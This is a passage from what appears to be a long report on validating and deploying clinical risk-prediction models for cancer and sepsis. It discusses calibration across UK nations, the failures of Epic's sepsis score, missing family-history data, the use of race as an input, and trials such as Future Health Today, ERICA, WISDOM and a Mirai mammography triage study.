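A model transferred only within the UK lost much less accuracy. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2025), in *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, built a successor to QCancer from the records of 7.46 million adults in England. It estimates the chance that a patient already has cancer, with separate estimates for 15 types. The researchers treated a cancer diagnosed within two years as already present. One version uses symptoms and background characteristics, and another adds blood tests.

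They tested both versions on 2.64 million people from other English practices and on 2.74 million in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The English test was close to an internal one, since those practices used the same record software and contributed to the same research database as the practices in the training data. The practices in the other three nations used different software. These are the AUROCs of the version with blood tests:

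| Cancer | Women, England | Women, other UK nations | Men, England | Men, other UK nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.865 |
| Lung | 0.926 | 0.923 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| Colorectal | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.899 | 0.886 |
| Pancreas | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.889 |
| Liver | 0.846 | 0.835 | 0.903 | 0.939 |
| Oral | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.849 | 0.830 |

Calibration in England was excellent, with slopes between 0.96 and 1.02 for every cancer. In the other nations, the predicted risks were too high for every cancer. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland think this was probably due to the outcome data. To identify cancers, they had hospital, death and cancer registry records as well as GP records for the English patients, but only GP records for patients elsewhere.

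Their counts support this explanation. They found cancer in 1.73% of the women in the English test and 1.21% of those in the other nations. If the two populations were otherwise alike, a model with perfect predictions for England would have an O:E ratio of about 0.7 in the other nations. The gap is far wider for liver cancer in women, with 364 cases among 1.28 million women in England and 73 among 1.37 million in the other nations. A fivefold difference between neighbouring countries is hard to believe, so the GP records probably missed most of these cancers. Recalibrating the model to match these records would lower the predicted risks by about 30% overall, and GPs would then refer too few patients.

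At NICE's 3% threshold, the new model without blood tests flagged 82.6% of cancers in men and 77.4% in women, compared with 78.1% and 66.0% for the existing QCancer. Adding blood tests hardly changed these figures. In the English test, the new model found 1,025 more cancers in men than QCancer did, but it also put about 50,800 more men above the threshold, or 50 for each extra cancer. In women, it put 33 more above the threshold for each extra cancer. Only about 2% of the extra men flagged had cancer, which is below NICE's 3% threshold.

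### Other models for early detection

Health systems differ so much that some developers now train on many of them at once. PRIME, a pancreatic cancer model with relatively few inputs, was trained on about 4.86 million adults aged 40 or over from 23 American health systems, then tested on 31 other systems and on UK Biobank, a large group of British research volunteers. Training on 23 systems makes a model less likely to depend on the coding habits of any one of them. Jia, Kundrot and colleagues (2023), in *A pancreatic cancer risk prediction model (Prism)*, also used records from a large American network.

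The ASCO Post's *Machine-Learning Model for HCC Risk Prediction May Outperform Current Methods* describes PRE-Screen-HCC, a model that estimates the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Researchers in Germany trained it on 80% of UK Biobank, whose volunteers are British, and tested it externally on American volunteers in All of Us. The best version combined demographic details, health records and blood tests, and had an AUROC of 0.88. Genetic data added little, and a version with only 15 routine inputs still did better than existing liver scores.

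The article has no separate AUROC for All of Us and no calibration results or PPV. It reports that the model worked well in people who were not White, but the two cohorts together had only 983 liver cancers among more than 900,000 people. Only some of those cases were American, so some ethnic groups in the American cohort must have had very few.

Very high AUROCs often come from tests inside one organisation. In *Identifying Patients at High Risk for Colorectal Carcinoma*, Ahuja, Meng and Shaukat (2026) trained a model on 87,825 screening colonoscopies at NYU Langone Health in New York and tested it on 21,957 others there. The AUROC was 0.93 for colorectal cancer and 0.98 for cancer or an advanced precancerous polyp. The results held across NYU Langone's hospitals and over time, which they describe as strong generalisability, but those hospitals belong to one system, so this is not an external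 validation. The 0.98 is also surprising, because polyps usually affect blood tests less than cancers do. Some codes from the year before the colonoscopy may reflect an earlier polyp or the reason for the examination, which could explain the high figure. Testing the model in another health system, with those codes removed, would help show whether they do.

Large language models can estimate cancer risk without being trained on cancer outcomes. *TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits a patient's coded record into chunks in date order. The language model summarises the first chunk and gives a provisional risk level, then each later call to the model updates the summary with the next chunk. A separate list of dated events keeps early findings from being lost. A final call uses the summary and the list to produce a score from 1 to 10 with written reasons. To look for a different cancer,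 the researchers change the name of the cancer in the instructions.

The TrajOnco researchers tested it on records from more than 30 US health systems, held by the company Truveta, where several of them work. For each of 15 cancers, they took 500 patients with the cancer and 500 of the same sex and similar age without it, and removed the last year of records before the diagnosis. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for colorectal cancer to 0.80, with the best results for liver and lung cancer. On one set of lung cancer patients, it was 0.785, compared with 0.796 for an XGBoost model trained and tuned on the records of about 170,000 lung cancer patients. With only 500 cases, a difference of 0.011 could easily be due to chance.

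Matching by age has a much larger effect. When the researchers stopped matching by age and used 250 people without lung cancer for each person with it, TrajOnco's AUROC rose to 0.871, probably because age predicts lung cancer so well. Comparing TrajOnco's 0.785 with the QCancer successor's 0.93 for lung cancer is therefore misleading, because the 0.93 includes the contribution of age and has no one-year gap.

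Accuracy also depends on how long before diagnosis a model makes its prediction. Oncoformer, a 2026 model, combines health records with chest X-rays, and its developers used data from about 3.67 million people. Its AUROC is 0.956 for cancer that is already present and 0.869 for predictions up to a year before diagnosis.

TrajOnco's score is not a probability, so a score of 7 doesn't mean a 7% or 70% risk. Nobody can check its calibration until a hospital counts how many of its patients with each score develop the cancer.

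### What Epic's sepsis score showed

The best-known failure of a widely installed model is that of Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and that the model produced an alert for almost one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

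Most of the disagreement was about what to count as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. The score could therefore rise because a doctor had started treatment, and Epic would count that as a correct prediction. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after treatment had begun. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic's definition is less useful to hospitals, though, because they buy such a model to find patients whom their doctors have not yet noticed.

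*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of Epic's sepsis model. Hospitals could not have guessed from Epic's information sheet where in that range their own results would fall.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each customer can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It was better than the old version everywhere, but the results still varied widely:

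| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that its own threshold of 14 catches. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate but kept its own sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be about 50%.

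Laboratory speed also mattered. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour, before a blood count was back, so the model could not have warned anyone. The figure at Emory was 10%. Cancer models work over months rather than hours, but they have the same weakness if they depend on a test that some clinics order late or not at all.

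### Family history and smoking

Health records often lack a patient's family history, one of the most useful facts about cancer risk. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland acknowledge that GPs do not routinely ask about it or record it. Their model treats a patient with no recorded family history as having none.

Validation can miss errors caused by incomplete records. Suppose that 10% of people have a parent or sibling with a certain cancer, which doubles their risk from 1% to 2%, and that doctors have recorded only half of these family histories. Most patients with no recorded family history then have a 1% risk and a few have a 2% risk, so the average is 1.05%. A model that gives all of them 1.05% is perfectly calibrated for the group, but it gives anyone whose mother's cancer wasn't recorded about half their true risk. Validation on the same records can't reveal the error, because the researchers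 don't know about the mother's cancer either.

Smoking data is the other weak input, and it matters most for lung cancer. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland filled in missing smoking, alcohol and weight data by multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the rest of the record and combines the results. They expect missing data to be a minor problem in practice because a clinician using the tool can ask the patient. That is reasonable for a GP with a patient in the room, but less so when software compiles a worklist overnight and there is nobody to ask.

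These details are probably missing most often for people who rarely see a doctor or have recently changed practice. Recent immigrants may also have relatives whose cancers were never diagnosed. In the British data, smoking, alcohol and weight records were more complete in England than in the other three nations, so how much guesswork goes into a risk estimate can depend on where the patient lives.

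### Sex, ethnicity and insurance

The QCancer successor is less accurate in women than in men. Its AUROC for any cancer in England is 0.844 in women and 0.876 in men, and at the 3% threshold it misses about 23% of women's cancers and 17% of men's. The mix of cancers explains some of this. For example, the model's AUROC for cervical cancer is only 0.694, perhaps because the disease often affects younger women and the risk does not rise steeply with age. But the model is also much worse at finding oral cancer in women (0.747) than in men (0.849).

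Other studies include too few women to tell whether a model stays accurate for them. Only 128 of the veterans with pancreatic cancer in Placido and colleagues' data were women. The researchers held back a tenth of patients for the final test, which would include about 13 of these women.

Ethnic groups raise the same difficulty. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland found broadly similar AUROCs across ethnic groups, with more variation for rarer cancers such as those of the liver and cervix. They calculated results for any group with at least five cancers. When people without cancer vastly outnumber those with it, the 95% margin of error for an AUROC of A is roughly:

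1.96 × A × √((1 − A) ÷ ((1 + A) × n)), where n is the number of people with cancer.

In a group with only five cancers, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so an excellent model and a mediocre one could produce the same result. Even if AUROCs are similar across groups, a predicted risk of 3% may not mean that 3% of patients in each group develop cancer.

In the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those expected from each group's sepsis rate. They did not compare patients by insurance. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital (one that treats many patients with little or no insurance), had the highest AUROC of the four hospitals. That is mildly encouraging, though the researchers attribute the differences between hospitals partly to how early and how often sepsis occurs, which has little to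 do with insurance.

For cancer, insurance probably matters because it affects how long a patient's record is. Zeng and colleagues cut lung cancer patients' histories to different lengths and ran TrajOnco on each version. The AUROC was 0.614 with about half a year of history and 0.789 with an average of 5.7 years. Americans who lose their insurance or change insurers may have to change doctors, and a new hospital may hold only a short history for them. How often people visit seemed to matter less, since the AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 whether patients had made few or many visits in five years. However, the study left out anyone with fewer than two visits, and Placido and colleagues excluded people with fewer than five recorded diagnoses, so both studies miss people who hardly ever see a doctor.

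### Should race be an input?

The argument over including race in these models is mainly about why recorded cancer rates differ between groups. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have the same age, symptoms and test results, but 3% of group A and 1% of group B have a cancer. A model that doesn't use race gives everyone a risk of 2%. At a 3% threshold it flags nobody, although everyone in group A should qualify. Supporters of including race point to errors like this one, which harm the group at higher risk.

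Suppose instead that the true risk is 2% in both groups, but half of the cancers in group B never reach the record because those patients have trouble getting a diagnosis. A model that uses race as an input would learn that group B has a risk of 1%. Doctors would then test patients in group B less and find fewer of their cancers, and the next version of the model would be trained on those records. This is the main objection to using race. Leaving race out reduces the error but does not remove it, because the model would estimate a risk of 1.5% for both groups.

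Using race as an input also has a practical problem, which is that racial categories are crude. The sepsis study's "other" category combined American Indian, Middle Eastern and multiracial patients, among others, and race was unknown for 8% of encounters at MetroHealth. But a model that omits race can still reflect it through other inputs. The QCancer successor, for instance, uses the deprivation of a patient's area, which may differ between ethnic groups. The use of race can be harder to see in a language model. TrajOnco receives race and ethnicity with the rest of the structured record, and can use them without anyone having set a weight for them.

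A cancer registry can help show whether missing records explain a difference between groups, because it also covers patients diagnosed at other hospitals. If the registry shows the same difference as the hospital's own codes, missing records are a less likely explanation and the case for using race is stronger. The registry still omits cancers that were never diagnosed.

### What a hospital can test before switching a model on

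A hospital can test the model on its own past records before any clinician sees an alert. It picks a date two or three years ago, has the model score every patient using only the data that were in the system by then, and checks who has since developed cancer.

Some of the most useful checks don't require any cancer cases. The hospital can compare its patients' records with the training data, including how many codes each patient has, how many people have no smoking history, and how often a blood count is available. It can also check what share of patients the model would flag, overall and in each ethnic group. In the Danish case, the difference between 22 and 188 codes per patient would have been a clear warning before anyone calculated an AUROC.

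The next check is whether the flags come early enough. In the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, so the new model was not relying merely on signs that clinicians had already acted. For cancer, a hospital could count only flags raised before the first referral or scan.

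Diagnosis codes don't reliably show who had cancer. Among veterans with a pancreatic cancer code in their records, only 32% were in the veterans' cancer registry. Some of the rest had received their cancer care elsewhere, but others had a code that referred to a past illness or an examination, or was entered by mistake. Placido and colleagues therefore counted patients as having cancer only if they had a code and appeared in the registry. A hospital that relied on codes alone could be testing how well the model predicts coding errors.

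Even with good data, most hospitals have too few cancer cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. The 357 English practices in the QCancer successor's test averaged 126 patients each with any cancer over two years, but only 13 with colorectal cancer and four with pancreatic cancer. At the same rate, a health system with 50,000 adults would have about 27 pancreatic cancers in two years. With so few cases, the margin of error around an AUROC of 0.80 would run from about 0.70 to 0.90. If the model predicted exactly 27 cancers, the O:E ratio would be 1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 1.46, so the predicted risks could still be about 50% too high.

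The PPV would be just as uncertain. If the system flagged 1% of its adults, or 500 people, and five of them had pancreatic cancer, the PPV would be 1%, with a confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. An ethnic group that made up a tenth of the patients would have two or three cancers, too few for any estimate. To reach the 200 cancers suggested for a calibration plot, the system would need about 15 years of records, and the oldest would reflect medical practice that has since changed.

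All this is also easier to do before installation. The four health systems in the sepsis study wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but could not because their staff already depended on the alerts.

Hospitals can study more cancer cases by combining their results, without sharing patient records. In the sepsis study, each site ran the same analysis on its own data and shared only the results. Ten health systems of 50,000 adults each would have about 270 pancreatic cancers in two years, enough for a calibration plot. But the plot would show calibration for the ten systems combined, so risk estimates could still be badly wrong at a system with unusual coding habits.

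## Do screening and early-detection tools improve care when they are tested?

Software that flags possible cancers can speed up testing, but no trial yet seems to have shown that it prevents deaths. A flag can prevent a death only if the software picks out someone whose cancer nobody has noticed, a clinician acts on the flag, and the patient turns up for the test. The test must then find the cancer at an earlier stage than usual care would have, and treatment must work better at that stage.

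Within a year, researchers can measure process outcomes, such as the share of patients who get a recommended test or the wait for a biopsy. A trial that measures stage at diagnosis needs more patients and more time, and one that measures deaths needs far more of both. Most studies therefore measure only process outcomes and assume that improving them leads to earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths.

### Blood-test flags in Australia

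Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*, randomly assigned 44 Australian general practices to use the Future Health Today software with either a cancer module or a kidney disease module. Practices may improve simply from having new software and contact with a research team, so the comparison group received the kidney module to give both groups the same software and contact. Forty practices, all but one in Victoria, completed the trial.

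Each night, the cancer module searched records for anaemia or low iron, a raised platelet count, or a raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the previous six months. It showed recommendations when a clinician opened the record and in a list that staff could review.

The main outcome was the share of flagged patients who received guideline-recommended follow-up within 12 months. It was 76.0% with the cancer module (2,820 of 3,709 patients) and 70.0% without it (2,693 of 3,846). A few unusually good practices can produce a six-point gap, because patients at the same practice share doctors. After the researchers adjusted for this, and for the practices' size and the affluence of their areas, the estimated difference was 2.6 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9), which is compatible with no effect or with a gain of almost eight points.

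In a planned second analysis that also adjusted for patients' age and sex and for practices' earlier quality-improvement work, the difference was 5.3 points (0.1 to 10.4). The same analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.12 (0.87 to 1.45), which is compatible with no effect. Because the interval excludes no effect on one scale but not the other, this is weak evidence, and Chima and colleagues don't rely on it.

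The researchers suspect a ceiling effect, meaning that care was already so good that the software had little left to improve. They had assumed that 30% of patients in the comparison group would get proper follow-up, and they chose a sample large enough to detect a 20-point rise. The actual figure was 70%. A further 20-point rise would have required reaching two-thirds of the remaining patients, some of whom had probably already had follow-up that the doctor recorded only as free text. The practices were also volunteers. The researchers assessed 775 and recruited 50, and nearly half of those in the final analysis had taken part in quality-improvement schemes before.

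The definition of follow-up was also broad. For a patient with anaemia, a repeat blood count or a prescription for iron counted as follow-up, though neither shows that anyone looked for bowel cancer. A stricter outcome, such as a colonoscopy or specialist referral, might have left more room for improvement.

Cancer diagnoses were too few to be the main outcome. Within the year, 26 flagged patients in the cancer-module group had a relevant cancer diagnosis, compared with 30 in the other group. The odds ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.79, so the module could have more than halved the odds of a diagnosis or nearly doubled them. A trial would need about 58,000 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth rise in diagnoses, and more after accounting for similarities among patients who share a doctor. At the average of 189 flagged patients per practice,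 58,000 per group would require more than 600 practices across both groups.

The software did not change how clinicians responded, because most GPs were already doing what it recommended and many practices hardly used the extra help. Each online teaching session drew between three and nine people, although the cancer-module group had 145 GPs. The trial also ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when practices had little time for new software. It therefore can't show what the module would do in a practice that follows up fewer results and uses the software every day.

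Chima and colleagues contrast their result with that of an earlier American trial, in which electronic triggers for abnormal results shortened the time to diagnosis of colorectal and prostate cancer. One trigger was a positive test for blood in the stool, which doctors order when they are already looking for cancer. Access to tests also differs between the two countries. Future software might avoid the ceiling by waiting a few weeks and flagging only patients whose follow-up is overdue.

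### ERICA and stage at diagnosis

The ERICA trial in England goes further by testing whether eRATs, the cancer-risk alerts for GPs, affect the stage of patients' cancers. Hamilton and colleagues report that earlier paper versions led GPs to investigate more patients, but nobody knew whether this changed the stage of the cancers or how long patients lived. In an earlier feasibility trial of the electronic tool for cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, installation and regulatory problems severely restricted the tool's use.

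The ERICA trial randomly assigned practices to use eRATs for six cancers or continue with usual care for two years from April 2022. The primary outcome is the share of those cancers diagnosed at stage 1 or 2, when a cure is more likely. That share was 35% in 2018. Pathologists determine the stage without knowing which practices had the software, so their hopes for the tool can't bias the staging.

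The researchers designed the trial to detect a 4.8-percentage-point fall in the share of cancers at stage 3 or 4. They admit that this is "quite large" and that a much smaller fall would still be worth having, but detecting one would need an impossibly big trial. A practice has only about 23 of these cancers with a recorded stage in two years. The calculation required 478 practices, and the target was 530 to allow for mergers and closures. *ERICA Study Powerpoint*, a page from the software supplier, Skyline, lists 477 practices taking part, one fewer than required. If ERICA finds no clear effect, a fall of two percentage points will still be possible.

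No results from the trial seem to have appeared yet. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), lists a completion date of October 2024 but no results. It also shows that the planned publication date has moved from October 2023 to December 2025, mostly after the pandemic interrupted recruitment. English cancer registry data also arrive about a year late.

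A rise in the share of early cancers would be an improvement only if the number of late cancers fell. Suppose that usual care finds 350 early and 650 late cancers. If the software leads doctors to find 80 more early cancers that would never have harmed anyone, the early share rises from 35% to 39.8%, which would meet ERICA's target even though there were still 650 late cancers. The researchers will also count all the cancers diagnosed in each practice and measure survival at 30 days and one year. These figures will help to show whether late cancers fell or doctors just found more harmless ones.

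The NHS-Galleri trial tested a different kind of tool, an annual blood test for many cancers at once, added to usual care. The trial's website reports that people who had the test had 16% more cancers diagnosed at stage I or II. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* reports that, for 12 cancer types chosen in advance, the combined number of stage III and IV cancers did not fall significantly after three rounds of testing. Stage IV cancers alone did become less common, so the test may have caught some cancers at stage III instead of stage IV. That could still help patients, but mortality data are needed to show whether it does. The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre says in *First results announced from trial of blood test for cancer* that longer follow-up, including these data, is still necessary.

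Counting stages might also underestimate the benefit of screening. In a Danish study of more than 817,000 women, which epocrates summarised in 2026, five-year survival with stage IV breast cancer was 74.7% when screening had found the cancer and up to 40 percentage points lower when it was found in other ways. Two stage IV cancers can evidently be very different diseases, but part of the gap may be lead time. A woman who dies in 2030 has survived four years if doctors found her cancer in 2026 and six years if they found it in 2024, even if she dies on the same day. Trials should therefore compare death rates in everyone assigned to each group, not survival after diagnosis.

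### Risk-based breast screening: WISDOM

The American WISDOM trial tested whether a risk estimate could replace age in deciding how often women have mammograms. Researchers randomly assigned about 28,000 women aged 40 to 74 to annual mammograms or to a schedule based on their risk. They estimated risk from clinical factors, breast density and a genetic test on saliva, so WISDOM tested risk-based screening in general, not software that reads only the health record. The group shares below come from Cancer Health, and the schedules come from HealthDay and NEJM Clinician.

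| Risk group | Share of women | Recommended screening |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (for example, a five-year risk of 6% or more) | 2% | A mammogram and an MRI scan in turn, one every six months |
| Elevated | 8% | A mammogram every year |
| Average | 62% | A mammogram every two years |
| Low | 26% | None until age 50 or a five-year risk of 1.3% |

The trial mainly tested whether the risk-based schedule was noninferior, meaning not worse than annual screening by more than a margin fixed in advance. It compared rates of breast cancer at stage IIB or higher, which were 30.0 per 100,000 women a year with the risk-based schedule and 48.0 with annual mammograms. The difference was −18 (95% confidence interval −40.2 to 4.1), according to epocrates. The trial met its target, since even the least favourable end of the interval is only about four extra advanced cancers per 100,000 women a year.

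The trial did not establish that risk-based screening lowers the rate of more advanced cancers, because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. With about 14,000 women in each group and a median follow-up of 5.1 years, the two rates amount to roughly 21 women and 34 women. Fernandez (2025), in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, nevertheless reports that the approach "can lower the chance of more advanced cancers". NEJM Clinician calls the results preliminary, which seems fairer.

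The absence of advanced cancers in the highest-risk group is weak evidence that the extra scans helped, because the group had only about 280 women. At their level of risk, about 17 of them would develop breast cancer in five years, and about one in ten of the cancers in the whole trial was advanced. Even without extra scans, the group would probably have had about two advanced cancers, with a fair chance of none.

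A bigger problem with WISDOM is that its two groups seem to have had nearly the same amount of screening. If every woman had followed her recommendation, the risk-based group would have had roughly 590 fewer mammograms per 1,000 women a year than the annual group. According to HealthDay, the actual difference was about 38. Many women in the annual group must have skipped mammograms, or many in the risk-based group must have had more than advised, and probably both. This would make a real benefit harder to find in an ordinary trial, but it makes a noninferiority trial more likely to succeed, because groups that receive similar care will have similar results. WISDOM is therefore reassuring about offering women a risk-based schedule, but much less so about what would happen if they all followed it.

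The trial also failed to reduce biopsies. In *The WISDOM Study*, the 2017 plan for the trial, the researchers hoped that fewer mammograms would safely reduce false positives and overdiagnosis. Biopsies were slightly more common in the risk-based group, by about one per 1,000 women a year. The change in screening itself was probably the reason, since 38 fewer mammograms per 1,000 women could not prevent many biopsies, and the extra MRI scans in the highest-risk group may have added some. The plan also called for randomly assigning about 65,000 women, more than twice as many as in the published comparison. MyPeBS, a European trial that also compares risk-based with standard screening and counts advanced cancers, should provide more evidence.

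### Prompts, orders and phone calls

Software can also search health records for people who qualify for a service but have never had it. The American BRIDGE trial used an algorithm to find patients whose family history qualified them for genetic counselling and testing. It then randomly assigned them to hear about these services from a chatbot or through the standard route, and uptake was similar. Because the algorithm had selected the patients in both groups, the trial could not show whether the algorithm itself leads more people with inherited mutations to a diagnosis. Testing that would require a third group whose records the algorithm did not search.

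Ordering tools have the simpler aim of saving clinicians time. Gold, Owens-Jasey and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of an EHR Order Set on Cancer Screening Order Rates*, studied a tool that lists a patient's overdue care on one screen and lets the clinician order each item with one click. It was available in community health centres that share one version of the Epic record system. In the last period of the study, clinicians in the clinics that used the tool most ordered bowel screening for 15% of patients due for it, compared with 11% in clinics that never used it. Use of the tool was not linked to the rate of cervical screening orders.

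This was not a randomised trial, and keen clinics may both use new tools and order more screening, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The cervical result makes that explanation a little less likely, since a keen clinic would presumably order more of both types of screening, but it also shows that one-click ordering doesn't reliably increase screening. The main problem was low use. Four years after the tool became available, about 74% of clinics and 95% of clinicians in the bowel-screening analysis had not used it. Gold and colleagues also counted orders, which may not lead to completed tests if, for example, patients don't return their stool kits.

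Prompts for lung screening can fail even earlier. In the US, eligibility depends on age and on pack-years, the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years of smoking. A record that lists only "former smoker" cannot trigger a correct prompt, so someone has to ask the patient for the missing details first. A trial that counts orders only among patients with a complete smoking history will miss this problem because it leaves out the people the software could not assess. It should count completed scans among everyone of eligible age, and preferably report cancer stage too.

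Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, ran a blood-count algorithm on patients who were overdue for bowel screening, and staff phoned those with high scores to offer a colonoscopy. These patients had not responded to ordinary reminders, and staff could call them without waiting for their next appointment. But a phone call can persuade people to have a colonoscopy whatever their score, so a fair test of the algorithm would be to call a random selection of overdue patients as well and compare how many cancers and advanced polyps the two sets of calls found.

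### Faster mammogram results in San Francisco

*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used Mirai scores to decide which women should get their mammogram results at once. The study took place at a safety-net hospital in San Francisco, where 92% of patients have public insurance or none. Radiologists there normally read screening mammograms after the women have gone home, so a woman with an abnormal result has to come back for more imaging and often again for a biopsy.

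Between December 2024 and June 2025, Mirai scored all 4,145 screening mammograms within moments of the scan and flagged 525 (12.7%). On one or two days a week, a coordinator offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if necessary, further imaging the same day. Of the 115 women flagged on those days, 100 accepted and 94 of those got the immediate reading. The 410 women flagged on other days were the comparison group, and neither they nor the radiologists knew about the flags.

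| Median time from the mammogram to | Expedited women | Flagged women on ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Completed further imaging | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
| Completed biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |
| Completed biopsy, women with cancer | 5.6 days | 74 days |

The differences are too large for chance to explain, though the last row compares only six women with ten. The researchers chose the days by the coordinator's availability, not at random, but the women's ages and breast density were similar on both kinds of day. Other women did not seem to wait longer as a result.

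However, the waits were short because staff read the images immediately, and 100 women picked at random would have had short waits too. Mirai helped direct a scarce service to the women most likely to need it, and did this fairly well. The eighth of women it flagged had 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found, a PPV of 3.2% and a lift of about 5.4. The share flagged in live use was also close to the 10% that Chung and colleagues had intended when they set the threshold. In an earlier study, another mammogram model was meant to flag 14% but flagged 29%, an excess that could overwhelm a small clinic.

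Doctors found cancer in 60 per 1,000 women who received the expedited service and in 2.3 per 1,000 of the women whom Mirai had not flagged on the same days. This gap shows only that Mirai can sort women by risk, because it would be the same if the service had made no difference to anyone.

The effect of the fast service can be judged by comparison with the flagged women on ordinary days. Cancer was found in 6 of 100 women in the fast-service group and 10 of 410 in the comparison group (24.4 per 1,000), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Incomplete follow-up could also explain some of the difference. The researchers followed women for at least three months, but a quarter of the biopsies in the comparison group took place more than 96 days after the mammogram, so some cancers in that group may not have been confirmed when the count ended. Nine women in the group also had not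 had the further imaging they needed.

Radiologists also requested more imaging for 31% of the expedited women, compared with 21.5% of the flagged women on ordinary days. They knew the expedited women were at high risk, and it is easier to request another image while the patient is still in the building. The extra imaging may have found one or two cancers, or it may only have led to more tests.

None of this shows that the score improved survival. Every woman in the study had a mammogram anyway, and most of the cancers would have been found a couple of months later through the usual process. Two months might matter for a fast-growing tumour, but the researchers did not measure when treatment began or how many women died. Two of the six cancers in the expedited group were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some cases of DCIS would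 never become dangerous. Six cancers are also too few to reveal a difference in deaths, however long the follow-up.

The study tested whether the hospital could run such a service, and it could. That may be worthwhile in itself for women who struggle to take a second day off work, though one woman whose care was expedited still did not return for further imaging.

### Extra tests, overdiagnosis and missed cancers

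Most flagged patients do not have cancer, so the most common harm of these tools is an unnecessary test. In Future Health Today, about 134 patients without a cancer diagnosis were flagged for each one with a diagnosis. An unnecessary repeat blood count does little harm, but a colonoscopy can occasionally injure the bowel. Routine data do not capture such injuries, so the ERICA researchers will estimate them from any increase in scans and endoscopies. They also plan to ask patients how it felt to hear that they might have cancer.

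In San Francisco, about 25 of every 100 women whose care was expedited were recalled for further imaging that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 19 of every 100 flagged women on ordinary days. Six extra false alarms per 100 women do modest harm if the women get an answer within two hours, but would do more with the usual five-week wait.

Overdiagnosis, a more serious harm, is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The patient may then have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, because these cancers look like any others under the microscope and are usually treated, so overdiagnosis can be detected only in data on groups of patients. *WISDOM Randomized Trial Comparing Risk-Based Versus Annual Breast Cancer Screening* notes that mammography has led to many more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma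 in situ (DCIS) without a matching fall in invasive cancers. If every case of DCIS would have become invasive, finding and treating them early should have made invasive cancers rarer.

A randomised trial can estimate overdiagnosis if it lasts long enough. A tool that finds cancers earlier produces more diagnoses at first and fewer later, because it has already found some of the later cancers. If the group with the tool still has more diagnoses in total after ten or fifteen years, the excess is probably overdiagnosis. Future Health Today followed patients for 12 months and the San Francisco study for as little as three months, so neither could distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. WISDOM provides a start towards an estimate, with 523 cancers in about five years, 22% of them DCIS.

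These harms have to be weighed against the cancers that doctors miss or find late. Hamilton and colleagues note that just under 20% of British cancer patients first come to hospital as an emergency, and that many of them had already told a GP about symptoms. They also cite an estimate that about 10,000 fewer people would die of cancer each year if the UK matched other European countries. A tool that found even a small share of these patients in time could justify a good deal of unnecessary testing. But tools also miss cancers. Mirai did not flag 8 of the 25 cancers in San Francisco, and the women it did not flag stayed in the slow queue.

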